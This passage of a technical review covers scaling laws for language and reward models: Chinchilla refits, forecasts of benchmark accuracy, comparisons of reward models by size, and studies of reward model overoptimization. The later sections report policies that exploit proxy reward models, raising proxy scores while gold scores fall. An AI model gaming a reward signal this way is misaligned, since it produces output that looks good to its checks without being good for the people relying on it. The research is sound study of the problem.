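| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

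The predictions match almost exactly for a model well inside the range of the data, but differ by nearly 3% at Chinchilla's size. The recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of more than three. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann et al.'s other two methods. Hoffmann et al.'s main conclusion held up despite the faulty fit because they had also reached it in other ways and then trained a large model to test it.

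Using the faulty ratio would also have done less harm than it seems, because the loss changes slowly near the best split. According to the refitted formula, a developer who followed the original coefficients at Chinchilla's budget would have wasted roughly 15% of the compute, whereas Gopher's split wasted about half.

Careful fitting doesn't remove all the uncertainty, either. For models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The runs barely constrain some coefficients. Adding back the five unusual runs changes $B$ from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but leaves $a$ at 0.51. Even a fit to 240 runs can be precise enough for some decisions and far too imprecise for others.

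### From loss to accuracy

Those two laws both concern loss on ordinary text. Developers usually care more about how well a model answers questions or writes code, and here the record is worse. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether performance $y$ on each task followed a simple function of the loss $x$ on held-out text,

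$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

which becomes a straight line after transforming the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the other 28, performance fell as the loss improved, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

The text used to measure loss can change which training data look best. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models trained on two different web collections fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which collection appeared better.

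Trends also differed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that two studies had in common, plotted performance against loss on the same text for both sets of models, and saw different trends on three of the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, performance rose in both studies, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise.

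The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it doesn't give the odds for the next scaling law. Lourie and colleagues say they may have missed biases shared by the two studies, and that better methods may make such laws more reliable. The earlier study also found that *average* error over many tasks followed a nearly straight line. An average can do this even when most of the individual tasks are erratic, and a reward model's headline accuracy is also an average of this kind.

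*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and partly attributes the mixed results to tuning problems, which a law for accuracy inherits from every earlier training stage. The review also cites evidence that models with the same original training data and the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size, architecture or settings. This is compatible with the irregular tasks, because two models with equal loss can perform equally well even if the curve linking loss to performance bends or jumps. Comparisons that mix model families, such as Fan and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, don't meet the condition of shared training data.

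### A forecast that mostly held

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did much better by predicting accuracy directly from compute. They trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. Their formula is

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

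where $Q$ is the accuracy and $C$ the training compute. As compute grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula can produce an S-shaped curve, which a plain power law in accuracy cannot.

The formula was fitted to runs with between $3\times10^{18}$ and $6\times10^{21}$ operations, excluding those within five points of guessing. It predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 points.

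Whether 2.0 points is impressive depends on how much accuracy changed over the same stretch. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve to all their runs, and its published coefficients give a rough answer for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the end of the fitted range | Accuracy at the largest run | Average error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40% | 71% | 5.6 points |
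| HumanEval (programming) | 30% | 40% | 1.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 47% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| LAMBADA (predicting a final word) | 72% | 76% | 2.6 points |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79% | 82% | 1.5 points |

The forecast for ARC-Challenge is excellent, and the one for GSM8K predicts most of a very large gain. The forecasts for LAMBADA and PIQA are about as good as assuming that accuracy would stop improving. Preference accuracy typically rises by one or two points per doubling of model size, so a 2-point error in a reward model forecast could miss most of the difference between neighbouring models.

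This study also shows that the closest fit need not give the best forecast. The flexible curve, a power law whose slope can change along the way, had an average R² of 0.993 on the runs used for fitting, compared with 0.986 for the simpler formula. On the larger models, the flexible curve's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average and the simpler formula's by 1.5. (A separate table gives the same ranking but puts the errors at 2.5 and 2.0 points, a difference the paper doesn't explain.) The simpler formula wasn't consistently better, as each formula predicted better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

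Predicting in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy, was worse still, with average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second step magnifying errors from the first. They say that the two-step fits often matched the fitted runs better. Their averages don't support this, but it clearly happened on at least one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where a two-step fit matched the fitted runs better than the flexible curve did but predicted the larger models less accurately. Anyone who argues from POLAR's loss to preference accuracy, and from there to better policies, is relying on a similar chain with more steps.

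Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI had earlier extrapolated much further, predicting GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that larger models did worse on some individual problems. That again suggests averages are easier to forecast than the individual results behind them.

Krajewski and colleagues report that their extrapolations become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and that reliability also depends on the training data. When they trained on web text alone, the models performed at chance on code and mathematics, so there was no trend to extrapolate. They give no prediction intervals, and they warn that later training on preferences may call for different formulas.

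### How a five-point fit compares

It might seem that the Apple study and POLAR tried to extrapolate about equally far, since one went 6.7 times beyond its fitted range and the other trained a model 7 times as large as any in its fit. But the first figure is for compute and the second is for parameters. Put on the same axes, the two look quite different:

| | Krajewski and colleagues | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
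| Runs available for the fit | about 40 | 5 |
| Range of model sizes in the fit | about 44-fold | 20-fold |
| Step to the largest model, in parameters | 2.5 times | 7 times |
| Step to the largest model, in compute | up to 6.7 times | about 470 times |
| Larger runs compared with the forecast | 10 | none |

The counts for the Apple study cover runs with the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and some benchmarks had fewer usable runs. Three of the ten larger runs share the same size and budget, so the ten test the forecast at only eight scales. The study is good evidence that accuracy can be predictable, but it provides little evidence about whether five points are enough to predict a model with hundreds of times the compute.

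More runs would help but wouldn't be enough. The Chinchilla paper used over 400 and still reported a faulty interval. A forecast's reliability depends mainly on the range of the runs relative to the distance to the target, on training settings that suit every scale, and on a test at a larger scale. The Chinchilla recommendation and the Apple forecasts met all three conditions reasonably well. Kaplan's recommendation relied on small models trained with unsuitable settings, and its straight-line fits didn't reveal the problem.

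### The same instructions, different exponents

A single team's sweep also can't show how much its results depend on unrecorded choices. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured this with 127 members of a graduate course. Each got the same instructions and three of 18 datasets, on topics such as house prices and credit risk. They trained simple models, such as decision-tree ensembles and linear regressions, on seven amounts of data and fitted a power law with a floor to each curve.

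Of the 1,648 fitted curves, 74.5% had an R² above 0.9. But when several people analysed the same dataset with the same kind of model, the standard deviation of their exponents averaged 14% of the mean, even though everyone used the same random seed and train-test split. The differences came from choices the instructions left open, such as how to fill in missing values.

The 14% spread comes from student projects with small models, so it may not apply to a professional team training reward models. For illustration, 14% of POLAR's size exponent is 0.006, more than twice the standard error that its five points imply. No statistic computed from one team's runs would reveal this kind of spread.

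Ding also found that the power law failed in some cases. Only 24% of lasso regression curves had an R² above 0.8. Lasso penalizes large coefficients, and with a fixed penalty and little data it shrank them all to zero, so it predicted the average every time and its error did not fall. Viering and Loog warn more broadly that some methods perform worse with more data, and they conclude that no universal formula describes learning curves. They advise researchers to allow for an error floor on many problems, try several formulas, and hold out part of the curve as a test, because a formula can overfit the curve.

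Published papers often make such checks hard for outsiders to apply. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey of more than 50 papers, which found that scaling laws are generally difficult to reproduce and that they depend on the formula, the training setup, the data collection and the fitting algorithm. The survey's checklist includes the starting values for the fit and how researchers validated the law. Reporting a seemingly minor detail like the starting values could have exposed the error in Chinchilla's interval.

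### What carries over to reward models

In one respect, reward models should be easier to predict than language models, because the Bradley-Terry loss and preference accuracy both measure how well the model ranks the same pairs. A language model's loss on web text is much less closely related to its score on a mathematics test. Reward models have this advantage only if the pairs are the ones that matter. The loss in POLAR's first stage is about as distantly related to human preference as loss on web text is to a mathematics score.

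Reward models are harder in other respects because they start from language models that someone else trained, often with different data and settings at each size. A sweep can therefore inherit size-dependent errors like those that misled Kaplan and colleagues.

Noisy labels add a problem that the Apple formula mostly avoids. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main analysis that a perfect model would score 100%, and they offer a version with a lower ceiling in an appendix. With human preferences, the ceiling matters much sooner. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises a reward model's accuracy from 68% to 72%, and that guessing gives 50%. Fitting the formula to these two points produces quite different forecasts depending on the ceiling:

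| Compute, compared with the 72% model | Forecast with a ceiling of 100% | Forecast with a ceiling of 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| 10,000 times | 85.5% | 80.4% |

At 10,000 times the compute, the forecast without a lower ceiling predicts higher accuracy than label noise allows, if labellers err as often as Stiennon's apparently did. At 100 times, the forecasts with and without the lower ceiling differ by only 2 points, no more than the typical error in the Apple study. Even a successful test at that scale would not show which ceiling is right, so a better approach is to estimate the ceiling separately by having several people label the same pairs.

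## Comparing released reward models of different sizes

Few developers can afford a sweep of their own, but anyone can look up how released reward models score on public benchmarks. Comparing these scores usually doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion usually also started from different language models and learned from different preference data, often with different training methods.

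### Two benchmarks and their scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users typed to chatbots. In five domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

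*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios. Part of the benchmark uses pairs of responses. The rest uses longer lists, where a model is correct only if it ranks the best response above each of the others.

A point of accuracy doesn't mean the same thing in these formats. If the Bradley-Terry model is extended to four responses, and all the bad ones are equally easy to spot, a pairwise accuracy of $p$ becomes

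$$A_4 = \frac{p}{3-2p}.$$

A rise from 80% to 85% on pairs then appears as a rise from 57% to 65% on RewardBench 2. Averages can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, leaves out the Ties subset, which doesn't fit how its judges work.

The scores below come from Malik and colleagues and from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

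| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 8B | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5) | 72B | 82.1 | not listed |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8B | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, v0.2 | 27B | 75.3 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| InternLM2 reward model | 20B | 56.3 | 62.9 |

A scaling law fitted to this table would show almost no effect of size, but size appears to matter much more within the Skywork family.

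### One dataset, seven models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part of the data. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples as a guide, and reward models helped to filter the rest. The team trained seven models on the same 26 million pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same training settings throughout. Four of them started from Qwen3 models:

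| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 2.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 4.5 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 1.8 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 2.2 |
| PPE, Chatbot Arena votes | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 1.4 |
| PPE, verifiable answers | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
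| JudgeBench (hard questions) | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 2.2 |

Larger models trained on the same data almost always score higher. The only exception is on JudgeBench, where the 4-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 1.7-billion one.

For the Qwen models, the average has a correlation of 0.991 with the logarithm of model size, yet the gain per doubling falls from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5. The three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, average 72.3, 77.1 and 85.8. Their gain per doubling rises from 3.0 points to 6.1, but the correlation is still 0.98. A straight line through the smaller models in each family overestimates the average of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.2 points and underestimates that of the Llama model by 4.4.

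It isn't clear why the largest Llama model does so well. The two smaller ones lie almost exactly on the Qwen curve. The largest comes from a different release (Llama 3.1 rather than 3.2), and Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a preliminary version of it in their development runs, so their training recipe may suit it best. They used a lower learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter models during development, then switched to a single rate for the final runs, and they report that the new settings made a negligible difference.

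The gains are concentrated in certain kinds of question. On RM-Bench, the largest Qwen model beats the smallest by 15.3 points when the worse answer has the more attractive style, but by only 1.6 points when the better answer does. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with length in their forum-vote experiment. On RewardBench 2, over a third of the 16.9-point gain comes from the Ties category, which has 102 of the 1,865 prompts but counts for a sixth of the score. Without Ties, the gain is 12.5 points.

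Other families give very different slopes. The InternLM2 scores come from the tables of Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Two newer papers add more sizes. *CodeScaler* (2026) covers reward models for programming, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes a training method called TCRM.

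| Family | Test | Sizes | Scores | Gain per doubling at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | Average of the seven above | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 58.8, 65.2, 67.1 | 3.3, 1.3 |
| CodeScaler | RM-Bench | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 78.8, 82.9, 84.1 | 3.3, 1.2 |
| Malik and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | RewardBench 2 | 8B, 70B | 72.8, 76.1 | 1.1 |
| TCRM (Qwen3) | RewardBench 2 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 32B | 29.0, 37.2, 53.2, 74.4 | 5.5, 7.2, 10.6 |

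The TCRM models started from Qwen3 and were tested on the same benchmark as the Skywork models, but their gains grow with size, while Skywork's eventually shrink. Perhaps a weaker training recipe leaves more errors that a larger model can correct. The comparison by Malik and colleagues is the most relevant to anyone considering a very large reward model, and it is discouraging. The 70-billion-parameter model is better on factuality, mathematics and Ties but slightly worse on the other three domains, and its overall lead of 3.3 points is not much more than two standard errors.

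### When 1.7 billion parameters beat 70 billion

Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that their 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average than INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 and the best earlier one in their comparison. The averages are 75.2 and 73.8:

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
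| RMB | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| PPE, Chatbot Arena votes | 67.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE, verifiable answers | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 72.9 | 70.2 |

This comparison is confounded, meaning that it mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences between the models. INF-ORM has 41 times as many parameters, or 5.4 doublings. If the Qwen models' gain of 1.5 to 2.2 points per doubling continued that far, size alone would put INF-ORM 8 to 12 points ahead. It is 1.4 points behind, so the differences in data, starting model and method would together give the smaller model an advantage of roughly 9 to 13 points. This estimate is crude because no Skywork-Reward-V2 model has more than 8 billion parameters.

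A comparison of Skywork's previous and new reward models suggests that the estimate is at least plausible. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but the previous one averages 69.1 and the new one averages 85.8. Better data and training therefore gained 16.7 points with no extra parameters.

The small model's win shows that a large model can lose its advantage when it is trained on old data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork's data might still beat a small one, and the trend within the family suggests it would. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that larger starting models would gain more, but that they left them out because of training cost and practicality. POLAR-7B's win over the 72-billion-parameter forum-vote model calls for the same caution, because POLAR-7B also had reference answers to work with.

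The amount of data does not explain the difference either. In an earlier version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial set, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform INF-ORM.

Some of the lead might come from preferences that language models share. GPT-4 rated the responses in RMB, with human checks, and Skywork's labellers included several large language models, including GPT-4o. A reward model that has learned such models' preferences will do well on RMB, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model's lead is widest. But that model also leads by 6.1 points on PPE's verifiable answers, where those preferences shouldn't matter.

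Comparing more models doesn't necessarily remove the confounding. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open models from the RewardBench leaderboard. The three with 27 billion parameters rank highest, and all three started from Gemma 2, whereas all five with 8 billion started from Llama. No regression on those eight models could separate the effects of size and starting model. The starting model also influences a reward model's values, as the paper's title indicates.

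### More samples instead of more parameters

A developer can also spend more computation on each judgement. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes criteria for a question, then critiques the responses and scores them from 1 to 10. An ordinary reward model returns the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. DeepSeek-GRM can write different criteria on each attempt, and adding up the scores from many attempts evens out some of its mistakes. A second model, the meta reward model, can rate the critiques so that only the scores from the better half are added.

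| DeepSeek-GRM version | Attempts per judgement | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 16B | 1 | 82.9 |
| 27B | 1 | 86.0 |
| 230B | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | 1 | 88.4 |
| 27B | 8 | 87.7 |
| 27B | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B, with meta reward model | 8 | 89.8 |
| 27B, with meta reward model | 32 | 90.4 |

Thirty-two attempts by the 27-billion-parameter model score as well as a single attempt by a model 25 times its size, and eight filtered attempts score higher. But the 27-billion-parameter model learned from about 1.25 million examples and then went through reinforcement learning, which added 1.5 points. For lack of resources, the two largest models got only 50,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. They also started from different language models. The table therefore can't show how much size would help if the models were trained equally.

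If the critiques are equally long, 32 attempts by the smaller model take around 23 times as much computation as one by the 671-billion-parameter model, which activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token. But the smaller model needs far less memory, and its attempts can run in parallel.

The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the score over four benchmarks rises from 67.9 with a single attempt, sampled with some randomness, to 71.0 with 32 attempts, a gain of 3.1 points. A single attempt without randomness scores 69.9. Measured from there, the gain is 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta reward model.

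Even with 32 filtered attempts, DeepSeek-GRM reaches only 63.2% on PPE's verifiable answers, below the 66.7% of an ordinary reward model that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained from the same starting model. On RMB, DeepSeek-GRM does better than the ordinary model, with 70.3% against 57.9%. Training data can matter more than extra sampling, as well as more than extra parameters. Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters and one pass per response, averages 73.3 on the same four benchmarks, slightly above the 72.8 of DeepSeek-GRM's best setting.

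Size can still help models of this kind when the method stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that training with larger judges mostly produced better policies. Among judges that reason before answering, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the largest.

### Saturated tests and familiar data

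The top scores on RewardBench, the only benchmark on which Liu, Wang and colleagues compared sampling with size, are close to the maximum, with the best Skywork model at 97.8. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raises the Qwen models' score by 0.3 points on RewardBench but by 2.7 on RewardBench 2, so a developer who looked only at the older test would think that increasing size no longer helped.

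High RewardBench scores are also a poor guide to performance on other tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that models which improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently improve elsewhere. For example, QRM is a reward model with versions based on Llama and Gemma. Its 27-billion-parameter version beats the 8-billion one on RewardBench, by 94.4 to 93.1, and on RewardBench 2, by 76.7 to 70.7, but the larger version averages 65.0 over all seven benchmarks and the smaller one 69.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in policy training.

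The models on the leaderboard are also not fully independent data points. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 shared a starting model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

Training data may overlap with the tests too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They found no further contamination with a stricter check that covered the responses as well and looked for shared runs as short as five words. This is a reasonable precaution, but word matching can miss reworded questions. The unpublished prompts in RewardBench 2 offer better protection, at least for models trained before its release.

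Filters of this kind don't remove the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained otherwise identical reward models on dozens of public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes did best on PPE's Chatbot Arena test, with 69.4%. Its average over all seven benchmarks was only 61.7, while the highest average for any dataset was also 69.4. On the Arena test alone, the Arena-trained model would be almost level with Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, which averages 77.8.

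## Whether larger or more accurate reward models train better policies

A reward model's benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how good a policy the model will train. Checking this directly is expensive because it requires training a policy with each reward model and having people judge the results. Most experiments replace the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labels pairs of responses, smaller proxy models learn from those labels, and a policy trains on a proxy's scores. The gold model then scores the finished policy, which shows how much of the improvement in the proxy's scores is real.

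### Gold and proxy models in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used models from the GPT-3 series, so their numbers are dated, but later studies still start from their formulas. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won.

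They optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, here with PPO, a standard algorithm. To put both on one axis, Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy by the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score $R$ followed

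$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards later. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimization. Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives a peak of height $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n, and of height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

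β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes, so the whole benefit of size came from the lower β. Modest changes in β can have a large effect on the peak. For example, if α is three times β, a 10% fall in β raises the peak by about 26%.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

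$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

When the noise in the proxy's score has the same variance as the gold score, half the apparent gain is real. This noise slows the gold score's rise but never makes it fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer works. On this reading, the smaller β of larger proxies means they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

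Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later sampled up to n = 60,000. That extends $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score among 10 responses to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it gave its highest score to a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34.

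More preference data also raised the gold score, though less regularly than size did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed near chance. Repeating the data barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two proxies with equal held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. If this held in general, a scaling law for the loss would greatly help to predict how good the trained policy would be. However, their proxies all shared one architecture, one gold model and one training method.

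*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. Its theory treats the quality of a response as a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of $m$ such draws lies on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. A limit on the KL divergence works in a similar way, because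 picking the best of $n$ responses costs about $\ln n$. If $K$ is the largest divergence allowed and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller term sets the limit. The formula implies that the KL divergence a policy can safely reach should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more units.

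To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each size they trained on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached at any n. Four two-parameter curves competed to describe how this peak depends on $M$. The smallest proxy gave these results:

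| Form | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $a + b\ln M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $a + b\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $a + bM$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

This rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it does not decide between the top two rows, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. Paired tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. If the two curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. They differ more beyond that range. For a further thousandfold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts 85% of the gain seen so far and $\log M$ predicts 111%.

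The curve fits well even at the low end, so there is little sign of the threshold of 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, perhaps because the proxies started from much stronger language models. But every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore describes the benefit of adding new prompts, and adding comparisons for the same prompts may help less.

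The peak also somewhat overstates what a developer working with real users could achieve, because finding the best n requires gold scores on the test prompts, which the developer wouldn't have. The search stopped at n = 8,192, so if the largest datasets could have supported more optimization, the limit would have flattened the top of the curve and favoured the square-root form.

The study provides limited evidence about the effect of size. It fits each proxy size separately and proposes no law across sizes. The researchers also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate what ideal reinforcement learning would produce.

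### Judges and policies for short stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* does train policies, and varies the size of both the policy and the judge (the generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text). The policies write short stories, a task where no program can check the answer. The gold model is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them. Reasoning judges write out their thinking before naming the better story, and answer-only judges skip that step.

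Each policy, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then learned from one judge through online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update lowers

$$L = -\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

This β is a setting of the training method, unrelated to Gao's coefficient. Δ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen story over the rejected one than a fixed reference policy does. The researchers saved a batch of stories every ten steps and used the gold model's judgements of them to compute an Elo rating for each stage of training. A 100-point lead in Elo means winning 64% of comparisons.

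On fixed pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. The policies usually came out the other way round:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 Elo | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
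| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of those. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

Higher accuracy also did not always produce a better policy among versions of the same judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven stages of its training, during which its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version.

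The reasoning judges were more prone to overoptimization than the answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

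When trained with reasoning judges, larger policies started to get worse sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from their starting points. The two findings need not conflict, because training steps and KL divergence are different measures.

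### How much the Elo gains prove

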